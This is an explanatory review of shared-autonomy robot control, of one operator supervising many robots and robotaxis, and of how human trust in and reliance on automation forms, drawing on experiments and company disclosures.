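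Javdani and colleagues also tried the method on a task where the person didn't steer the robot. Twenty-eight people tied ribbons round four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The robot used the person's hand movements to estimate which box they would take next, and moved towards the others. People spent less time waiting, and less time with a hand very close to the robot's, than they did when the robot made one prediction and stuck to it. The results for total time were mixed, partly because a robot that commits to one box can use a better motion planner.

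### Adding the operator's gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, used this habit in a system they developed at Amazon. An eye tracker on the monitor records where the operator is looking, and the software keeps only steady looks of at least a tenth of a second. It combines these with the joystick movements to update its estimate of which of six objects in a tote, a shallow warehouse container, the operator wants.

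Arbitration depends on the entropy of that belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The entropy is scaled to be 1 when all the objects are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The operator's command gets a weight equal to the scaled entropy, and the robot's pull towards the likely objects gets the rest. For the two bins, the belief of 0.73 to 0.27 has an entropy of 0.84, so the robot's pull would get a weight of only 0.16. After the second push, that weight would be 0.47. Control passes to the robot gradually, and it can return to the operator if they look or steer elsewhere.

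The software plans ten steps ahead rather than averaging two finished commands. It looks for a path that satisfies both parts of this weighted goal while staying a minimum distance from obstacles and within speed limits. This addresses the problem of the post, because a path through the post isn't allowed, whatever the weights. However, Genua and colleagues tested how people retrieved items and didn't report what happens when the operator and robot choose opposite sides of an obstacle.

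Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items from the tote in a set order. They averaged 4.4 seconds per item, against 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier systems that use distance to decide how to combine the person's commands with the robot's. They also needed at least 60 per cent less joystick input. The system reached 90 per cent confidence in one object after an average of 2.6 seconds.

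These gains can't be credited to gaze, because the new system differed from the others in both its eye tracker and its arbitration rule. Genua and colleagues left a comparison with and without gaze for future work. The system still needs a list of the objects the operator might want.

### Doing without a list of goals

It is easy to list the possible goals when there are three cups on a table, but hard when a drone could land anywhere. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presented a system that needed neither a list of goals nor a model of how the operator behaves. It learned by trial and error from rewards. At each moment, a neural network took in the vehicle's state and the operator's command, and scored every possible action by the reward it would probably lead to.

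The system discarded actions that scored too low and, from those left, chose the one closest to what the operator had asked for. Suppose four actions score 10, 8, 5 and 0 points above the worst one. A tolerance of 0.6 sets the cutoff at 40 per cent of the best score, or 4 points. If the operator chooses the action worth 5, the system carries it out unchanged, although two others score higher. If they choose the one worth 0, the system substitutes the most similar of the other three. Reddy and colleagues wanted to leave reasonable commands alone because people steer by watching what their actions do, and they steer worse if the machine keeps overriding them.

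Twelve people tested the software in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player could see the flags. With the software's help, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less than when playing alone. The player and software together also landed successfully more often than the software alone. They crashed more often than it did, however, because the software alone could fly cautiously without looking for the right place to land.

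Four people then had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object. They rarely reached the pad without the software's help. When they had that help, they turned the camera towards the object and then left most of the flying to the software.

Without a list of possible goals, the system needed hundreds of practice flights, most of them in simulation, and someone or something had to signal whether each attempt had succeeded. In simulated tests with a slow-reacting pilot, it did better when Reddy and colleagues gave it the possible landing sites and a model of the pilot, so designers who know the goals have good reason to supply them.

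Newer systems start from robot software that has already learned many tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined such a model with an operator's commands without retraining it. The model gets its goal from the instruction, and the operator corrects it when it goes wrong. They compared three ways of setting the robot's weight α while the operator is steering:

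- takeover, where α is 0 and the operator has full control;
- equal blending, where α is 0.5;
- agreement-based blending, where α depends on the angle between the two commands.

Under the last rule, α is close to 1 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and close to 0 when they are opposed. In all three cases the model has full control when the operator isn't steering.

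Thirteen people used the system to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. Fourteen did two other tasks in simulation.

| | Success, real arm | Success, simulation | Workload, real arm (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – |
| Operator alone | 34.5% | 44.0% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 65.5% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 44.0% | 38.5 |
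| Agreement-based blending | 67.2% | 75.0% | 41.2 |

On the real robot arm, all three combinations did significantly better than the operator alone, and people steered less than half the time. The operator and the model both performed poorly on their own, but combining them worked because they failed at different things. The model could handle objects but often did the wrong task or got stuck, and a brief correction let it continue.

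It isn't clear which rule is best. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm and agreement-based blending had the highest in simulation, but Zhou and colleagues tested the rules only against manual control, not against each other. Equal blending didn't help at all in simulation, probably because one task required the operator to keep giving commands directly opposed to the model's, and the two cancelled out when weighted equally.

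Agreement-based blending doesn't remove the danger of hitting the post either. The commands (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, so the rule gives each a weight of one half and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this failure and suggest that the operator back the arm away by giving a command directly opposite to the model's, which gives the operator nearly all the control. The method that did best on the real arm avoids the problem because it doesn't blend commands, so it is strictly traded control rather than shared autonomy.

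The advantage also depends on the operator. An expert doing altered versions of simulated tasks succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time alone and 92.6 to 97.4 per cent of the time with the combined methods, but the combined methods cut the expert's finishing time from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13.

### Dividing a building task into stages

Another approach is to give the operator and the robot different parts of the job. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, did this with a two-armed robot that drills holes in concrete and installs brackets. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and steers with handheld controllers. To drill a hole, the operator chooses the spot, brings the drill near it and later withdraws it, while the robot aligns the drill with the wall and drills. The system can also blend both sets of commands within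 a stage, using weights that are set in advance and change only between stages.

Ten beginners tested the system in a laboratory mock-up of a building façade. They made 100 attempts at each task under manual control and 100 with the work divided. The robot also made 100 attempts by itself.

| | Manual control | Divided work | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes drilled successfully | 53% | 82% | 96% |
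| Average distance from the mark | 36.4 mm | 23.3 mm | 15.0 mm |
| Average drilling time | 92.5 s | 38.7 s | 15.0 s |
| Brackets placed successfully | 4% | 81% | 97% |

The distances and times cover only successful attempts. An attempt was successful if it left a measurable hole and the drill didn't jam, time out or trigger a safety stop. A hole more than three centimetres from its mark could therefore count as a success, although a builder would probably reject it.

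Under these conditions the robot did better without a person. But Chen and colleagues had calibrated its cameras and defined its targets beforehand, and it couldn't make a new plan if something changed. When they disturbed the drilling task beyond what the robot could correct, dividing the work between the robot and a person made the system more resilient. Operators also found sharing the work much less demanding than manual control. The results support keeping a person involved where conditions vary, but not adding a person's steering to a routine that the robot already performs well.

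The operator failed the bracket task almost every time under manual control, because it required swinging the arm round to the other side of the concrete plate with a poor view and joints that were hard to coordinate. Giving the robot that manoeuvre and the final alignment left the operator with four of the six steps. The number of steps a robot takes over is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps. Chen and colleagues warn that very different divisions of work can produce the same ratio.

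### Speed and the feeling of control

In the Amazon experiment, participants rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 5.80 with the better of the two older ones, which isn't a significant difference. Yet the new system gave the robot an average weight of 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the older one. This complicates the conclusion the grasping study could suggest, that faster assistance always reduces people's sense of control.

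Participants felt least in control with the system that made them steer the most. It needed more than five times as much joystick input as the new system and scored only 3.10 for control. It pulled towards several objects at once, according to their distance, and in a crowded tote it often pulled towards the wrong one. Participants described its behaviour as abrupt and gave it 2.80 for doing what they expected, while the other two systems each scored 6.35.

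This suggests that people's sense of control depends less on how much they steer than on whether the robot does what they expect. It fits a complaint from one participant in the grasping study that the hindsight method "did things that I was not expecting". It would also explain why practice might help, as another participant in that study thought it would. The evidence is still modest, because twenty people are too few to show that two systems feel equally controllable, and the older system with the high rating had the advantage of knowing the correct object beforehand.

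In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to time help better by detecting when operators were frustrated, tired or stressed. Their software estimated these states from operators' faces, pulses and arm movements, and moved one of the robot's arms for the operator if the signs lasted a second. Thirty people worked in three groups of ten. The average rating for overall control was 5.8 out of 10 without help, 6.5 with help triggered by the geometry of the task, and 7.4 with help triggered by emotion.

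Surprisingly, both groups with help felt more in control than the group that did everything by hand. But Liang and colleagues report only averages and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, and different people used each system. Their detector also identified the operator's state correctly only 26 per cent of the time, so if emotional timing made the difference, it relied on a very inaccurate signal.

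A user's experience may matter as much as the system's design. Zhou and colleagues asked a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who had often operated robot arms in research studies, to try their system at home. With the real arm, he finished 15.5 per cent faster with assistance and succeeded just as often. But he ranked manual control first and rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, against 36.7 to 44.2 for the assisted methods. The participants without disabilities had shown the opposite pattern, and none of the 13 who used the real arm ranked manual control first.

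He might have come to like the assisted methods if he had been trained on them and told which one he was using. One person's preferences are also weak evidence of what others with similar injuries would prefer. Still, his case shows the risk of choosing a system for disabled operators based on the completion times and preferences of people new to robot arms.

### Who has the last word

Letting go of the joystick stops the arm under direct control, but under shared autonomy it often gives the robot more control. This can be useful, for instance when one person looks after several robots. However, a startled operator who releases the stick to stop the arm may find that it keeps moving.

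| | While the operator steers | When the operator lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | The arm adds assistance to the command | The arm keeps moving to lower the expected cost |
| Reddy and colleagues, video game | The command goes through if it scores well enough | The software flies alone |
| Reddy and colleagues, drone | The command goes through unchanged | The software flies alone |
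| Genua and colleagues | The command counts for less as the goal becomes clearer | The last commanded position still counts, with the same declining weight |
| Zhou and colleagues, takeover | The operator has full control | The model has full control |
| Chen and colleagues, with the override button | The operator's command replaces the robot's, within safety limits | The programmed task resumes |

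The operator has the least direct control in the Amazon system. Once the software assigns a very high probability to one goal, pushing the joystick has almost no immediate effect on the arm. The push serves mainly as evidence that the estimate is wrong, so the operator has to change the estimate before they can redirect the robot. This works well if the software updates quickly on new evidence, but badly if it has assigned a very high probability to the wrong goal.

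The feeding study had a milder version of this problem. The camera sometimes misjudged the position of a bite slightly, and when people tried to nudge the fork into place, the software kept moving it back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such a struggle and reducing the assistance. Zhou and colleagues used a simple safeguard on the real arm. After the operator opens or closes the gripper, the model can't reverse that choice for five seconds.

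Chen and colleagues give the most explicit order of priority. An emergency stop overrides everything, followed by limits on force and working area, then the operator's override, and finally the robot's programmed actions. While the operator holds the override button, the system ignores the robot's command completely, so the two commands can't be averaged into a movement that matches neither. While the drill bit is in the wall, however, the operator can stop the robot but can't steer it, because a sideways push could jam or break the drill.

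An override is useful only if operators notice that the robot has taken control. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a message appeared on the screen at each intervention, but people concentrating on the camera image overlooked it. Some kept steering while the robot was moving the arm, which caused minor conflicts over control. The handle in the operator's hand also moved with the robot's arm, but even that didn't always make the change clear.

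## One person supervising many machines

In most experiments on shared autonomy, each operator works with only one robot. Firms usually want one person to supervise several, because this spreads the operator's cost across more robots. An operator who costs £20 an hour adds £20 to the hourly cost of a single robot, but only £2 per robot when supervising ten. However, each of those ten robots can then have at most six minutes of the operator's time per hour on average.

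### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long an operator needs to correct it or give it new instructions. In *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023), neglect time ends when the robot's performance drops noticeably, so it can end while the robot is still moving.

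Each robot goes through a repeating cycle of one interaction followed by one period of neglect. The operator is needed only for the interaction, so the number of robots that fit into one cycle is

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, is 1 + 9/1 = 10. While the first robot works, the operator helps each of the other nine for a minute, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

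Ten is an upper limit. With ten robots, the operator is busy every minute of the shift and has no time to look for mistakes that the robots haven't reported. The calculation also assumes that the operator understands each robot's situation at once. If the operator needs 30 seconds to work out what has happened before giving the minute of help, the interaction time is 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 1 + 9/1.5 = 7.

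Robots don't take turns, either. Suppose they call at random, and both the repairs and the gaps between calls vary around the same averages, following an exponential distribution. A standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| | Five robots | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's cost per robot, at £20 an hour | £4 | £2 |
| Share of the time the operator is busy | 48% | 83% |
| Average wait for help | 31 seconds | 2 minutes |
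| Average number of robots working | 4.3 | 7.5 |

Giving one supervisor ten robots instead of five halves the labour cost per robot but makes a robot's average wait for help about four times as long. If the robots needed help strictly one after another, nine of the ten would be working at any moment.

The worst case is a fault that the robots share. If a network failure stops all ten at once and each needs a minute of help to restart, the last one waits nine minutes, and the ten wait 45 minutes in total. If the fault is unfamiliar and each restart takes two minutes, the last robot waits 18 minutes. The first will need help again after 11 minutes, while the operator is still restarting the sixth.

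### What experiments have found

Estimates of fan-out vary widely with the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot in a simulated search-and-rescue task while also solving puzzles. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't, which in whole robots is two per person and one per person.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives timings for a robot arm practising four tasks with occasional human help. The least demanding task, which involved a disk, ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of intervention, while the most demanding, which involved a test tube, ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42. At those rates, an operator shared by ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, and the fan-out formula would allow more than 30 robots per person even for the test tube. But the timings come from one robot, and nobody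 in the experiment supervised ten. According to the paper, the averages put no limit on how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot might wait for help.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. Beyond about eight robots, each extra one added less and less. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task, and the paper's own later swarm experiments included tasks with no plateau. The paper also describes a study by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, who found that interface design strongly affected how many robots a person could control at once.

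*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested robots that reach for things by pushing other objects out of the way, with a person suggesting what to push when the planning software needed help. An operator guided robots through 20 random scenes one at a time, then through the same scenes in five groups of four. The researchers ran this whole experiment twice. Each scene had a limit of 300 seconds, so 20 scenes take at most 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one and at most 25 minutes in groups. In groups, planning took slightly longer and the success rate was lower. The software waited an average of 15 seconds for the operator, so a queue was already forming with only four robots.

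In *From One to Many* (2024), operators who interacted with larger active groups within a swarm had a higher mental load but also a stronger sense of flow, or absorption in the task. Longer sessions made the task seem harder, and the paper suggests reducing the number of active robots as a session goes on.

### Steering a group as one machine

Shared control, which blends the operator's commands with the robot's own, can raise fan-out by shortening each interaction. If it cuts the minute of help to 20 seconds, fan-out rises from 10 to 1 + 540/20 = 28. A more radical approach lets one command move the whole group, so that the operator's work no longer grows in proportion to the number of robots.

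*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes, develops this approach for drones. The drones have to stay in contact with one another while the operator steers. The software gives each pair of drones a link whose strength depends on how far apart they are and whether at least one has the other in its camera's view. From all the links it computes a number that is above zero only if the whole network is connected. Each drone then adjusts its movement to keep that number above a minimum.

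The operator holds a handle that can push back. When a movement would strain the network, the handle resists in proportion to the strain, so the operator can feel the problem without having to check every drone on a screen. Bernard built three ways to steer:

- The operator flies one leading drone, and the others follow because they have to stay connected.
- The operator moves a virtual point that pulls on several chosen drones as if by elastic.
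- The operator moves the centre of the group, and can also turn the formation or make it larger or smaller.

Twenty people tried these methods with simulated drones, with and without force feedback about the state of the network. When they flew a single leader, the feedback made them significantly faster and made the method seem more effective. When they used the elastic point, the feedback made the method seem more effective but didn't make them significantly faster. When they steered the centre of the group, the feedback made control more intuitive and they explored a larger area.

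These results support using touch to convey the group's condition to the operator. They don't show how many drones a person can supervise, because the tests compared feedback with no feedback, and each method had its own scenario. Group steering is better suited to drones that move together than to warehouse robots that get stuck separately. A drone with a failed motor needs individual attention, so the fan-out calculation applies again.

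### Advice and direct driving

Companies that run driverless vehicles have described their remote staff in some detail, though these accounts are mostly self-reported. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of the companies how their remote staff work. In their replies, the companies distinguished between advising a vehicle and driving it remotely.

An adviser answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software decides whether and how to act on it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate. A lorry is supposed to make itself safe if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the motorway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say that their staff only advise. In Motional's example, a car stops in a blocked pick-up area and proposes a plan, and the remote agent approves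 the plan or replaces it with another.

According to Tesla's letter, its operators can also nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says it does not use remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

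One person can look after more vehicles by advising them than by driving them remotely. An adviser can answer one car in seconds and turn to another while the first carries out the manoeuvre. Someone driving a car remotely has to watch it until it stops, so their fan-out is one for those minutes. Remote driving is also more sensitive to connection delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average one-way delays for the companies that range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says no study or federal standard has set a limit for advice. Tesla, the company that allows remote driving, gave no figures for delay.

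A remote agent who cannot steer a car can still cause harm by giving it bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies all say that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions, but in this case the software made the final decision and got it wrong. An agent who answers dozens of cars in turn also has little time to study each street.

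### How many vehicles per person

Waymo says in its letter that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars will be parked or charging. Waymo doesn't assign each agent a set of cars to watch. When a car sends a request, an available agent answers it and then returns to a common pool. Waymo treats its actual ratios as confidential.

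Waymo's other figures put a firmer limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company reports more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per trip. If Waymo's numbers are right, people can't be doing most of the driving. They could still be involved briefly in most trips, and all seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their staff step in. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

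Waymo's ratio of cars to agents may have changed since February. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October 2026, which would be 57 cars per agent if the company had hired no more agents since then.

Goldman Sachs estimates that China has six vehicles for each member of the remote staff and forecasts 26 by 2035, according to Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. The gap between six and 43 may come partly from whether people count agents on duty or all agents employed. A firm needs at least four people working 40-hour weeks to keep one desk occupied day and night, so 43 cars per agent on duty is only about ten per agent employed. The number of cars per agent employed matters more for the wage bill, while the number per agent on duty matters more for how long a car waits.

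Better software lengthens neglect time, but the calls that remain may take longer. Remote staff at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai told Wong that the cars now get round parked vehicles and street-cleaning lorries that used to trigger requests for help. The staff, who say they never drive the cars, spend more of their time on passengers. One took a call from an angry rider who had been frightened by an ordinary U-turn. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said in an interview published by KrASIA that the number of staff per vehicle will not rise significantly as the fleet grows. Even if that ratio stays constant, ten times the cars would require ten times the staff.

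### When every car calls at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses. These checks took little staff time when a single car met a broken light, but they overloaded the staff when hundreds of cars met dark signals at once.

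*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

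The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected poor queue management as well as a shortage of staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order in which agents answer then matters, because they can't free a car at the back of a jam until the one at the front moves. The fan-out formula ignores this because it treats each robot as independent.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of requests, but it also removes some of the human checking that the company had introduced out of caution.

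On 31 March 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt. More remote staff would not necessarily have helped, because if the fault lay in a system that all the cars shared, staff could do little for any of them until engineers had repaired that system.

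Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. These measures could prevent a queue from building up over an evening. They would do much less when a hundred cars stop in the same minute, because a stopped car stays in the road even after it is taken out of service.

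## How trust in a machine forms and when people rely on it

An operator supervising ten machines can't watch them all and has to decide which ones to leave alone. That decision depends largely on how much the operator trusts each machine. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which means relying on a machine when it is wrong or more than its reliability warrants. Operators who trust a machine too little underuse it, as in the paper mills Lee and See mention, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

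### What trust draws on

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has met the operator's goals. Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. For example, an operator might trust a pallet robot because it has stacked 5,000 boxes without dropping one, because it weighs each box before choosing where to put it, or because its makers designed it for these boxes.

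The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to grow as it does between people, starting with predictability and ending with faith. When she and Neville Moray tested this, they found the reverse. Their participants, who had read a description of what the automation was for, began with faith. Lee and See conclude that there is no fixed order, because people base their trust on whatever information they have. With a new machine, people have a description of its purpose but no record of its performance.

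Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile. If an operator knows only the pallet robot's past performance, the first dropped box gives them a reason to doubt everything it does. An operator who also knows that the robot takes box weights from a database can check whether someone entered the wrong weight.

People use their senses and hearsay, as well as reasoning, to judge whether to trust a machine. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computer control took those signs away. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this.

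According to Lee and See, trust should be calibrated to what the machine can do and have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they rate it at 7 out of 10 both for a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time and for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. Trust should also adjust when conditions change, for instance when dust covers a camera.

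### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changes from one trial to the next, in an experiment described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

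Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it reads

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is the performance of the operator and plant together, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4, where 4 means the pump was off its setting by about 35 per cent. The label t marks the current trial and t−1 the one before. Including trials before t−1 didn't improve the fit.

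Suppose performance has been steady at 80 per cent with no faults, so trust has settled at 9.1. A fault of size 4 then occurs on a single trial and lowers performance to 60 per cent, after which everything returns to normal.

| | Trust |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 |
| Trial with the fault | 4.9 |
| One trial later | 8.2 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 |

The equation therefore predicts that trust will drop suddenly, rebound sharply and then return slowly to its old level. If the fault were permanent and performance stayed at 80 per cent, trust would keep falling for several trials and settle at about 5.0. Lee and See report that trust keeps falling during a lasting fault until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In the equation, trust can recover during a lasting fault only if performance improves.

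The model describes these experiments better than it describes trust in general. With perfect performance and no faults, its predicted trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. It also predicts that trust will eventually recover in full, but Lee and See say that trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable again. They suggest that operators who had switched a pump to manual could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. The participants were also inexperienced, as Raeth and Reising note, so a veteran plant operator might react less strongly to a single fault.

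A fault in one automatic controller reduced trust in that controller, but not in similar ones that worked independently of it. A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size. Participants lost more trust over a small fault with erratic effects than over a large constant one, probably because an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 20 per cent low.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

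Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also asked participants how confident they were in their manual control. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much they used the three automatic controllers. Those figures include the effect of individual bias, so they can't be attributed to trust and self-confidence alone.

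Confidence in their own ability helps explain why people with the same opinion of the same machine use it differently. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

People can also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation copied each participant's past performance. The two were equally good, but participants still had more confidence in themselves. Improving an operator's trust won't produce appropriate reliance if the operator's self-confidence doesn't match their ability.

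Small differences in trust can grow. An operator whose trust in the automation is slightly below their self-confidence takes manual control, doesn't see the automation succeed and so has no reason to trust it more. If their trust is slightly higher than their self-confidence, they switch the automation on, watch it work and come to trust it more. Lee and See think this feedback could explain why some operators settle into fully manual control and others into fully automatic control.

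### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang and colleagues examined smaller changes in trust with an automated aid that failed more often. Seventy-five people, with an average age of 23, tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated their trust. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

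Failures changed trust more than successes did. To some extent this is what a sensible person would do, though it can look like a bias. Someone who has seen an aid give 8 right answers out of 10 would put its reliability at 80 per cent. Another right answer raises the estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent, while a wrong one lowers it to 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent. The failure changes the estimate about four times as much because failures are rarer.

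The effect of outcomes on trust is harder to defend. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust if their own final answer was also wrong than if they had ignored the advice and answered correctly, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. An operator who catches a machine's errors may therefore go on trusting it more than they should, because those errors had no bad consequences.

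### Measuring appropriate reliance

To judge whether people rely on a machine appropriately, researchers need to know what each person would have done without it. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures for tasks in which people answer once alone and again after seeing advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Scoring highly on both requires telling good advice from bad, because someone who always follows the machine scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the opposite scores.

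*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied these measures to 223 dermatologists. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", and could revise each rating after seeing an AI system's rating of the same image. The doctors knew the system was about 80 per cent accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong.

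| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, advice right | 139 | 1,245 | 10.0% (relative AI reliance) |
| Doctor right at first, advice wrong | 487 | 82 | 85.6% (relative self-reliance) |

The doctors mostly stuck to their first answers. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65 per cent, although the AI system was right 79 per cent of the time. The scoring slightly understates how much the advice changed their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer for a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60, so a doctor who moved from 30 to 55 after seeing the advice was still marked wrong.

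Doctors who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. They accepted more of both its good and its bad advice, so their trust wasn't better calibrated. Greater trust could still have made them more accurate, because good advice could have helped them in 1,384 cases and bad advice could have hurt them in only 569. If relative AI reliance had risen by ten percentage points and relative self-reliance had fallen by ten, the doctors would have corrected about 138 more of their own errors and accepted about 57 more of the system's. With a less accurate system, the same increase in trust could have done more harm than good.

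The dermatologists with a greater tendency to trust technology trusted this system more, and through that trust they accepted more of both its good and its bad advice. These results don't support Lee and See's suggestion that generally trusting people might be better at adjusting to what a machine can do. More experienced doctors trusted the system less, and so accepted less of both. They were hardly more accurate than their junior colleagues. With the advice, accuracy rose from 64.1 to 65.2 per cent among doctors with over five years' experience, and from 63.5 to 64.3 per cent among the others.

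### When reliability changes

Well-calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested whether people's trust does this. They recruited 80 people online to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. The split was 51 to 49, which made the task hard enough to give participants good reason to want help. An automated assistant recommended an answer each time. For one group its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 trials, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50. Everyone learned the right answer after every trial.

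Average trust didn't follow the assistant's reliability in either group. People who started with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even once it was no better than chance. Feedback after each of 300 trials wasn't enough to correct first impressions. This group's accuracy did follow the assistant's reliability, and more closely than the other group's did, which suggests that they kept taking its advice as it got worse.

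*How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found much more responsive trust among 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway while they were free to watch videos. They rode first in sunshine and then in heavy rain, when visibility was poor and half their payment was apparently at stake.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
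| Times the driver took manual control | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

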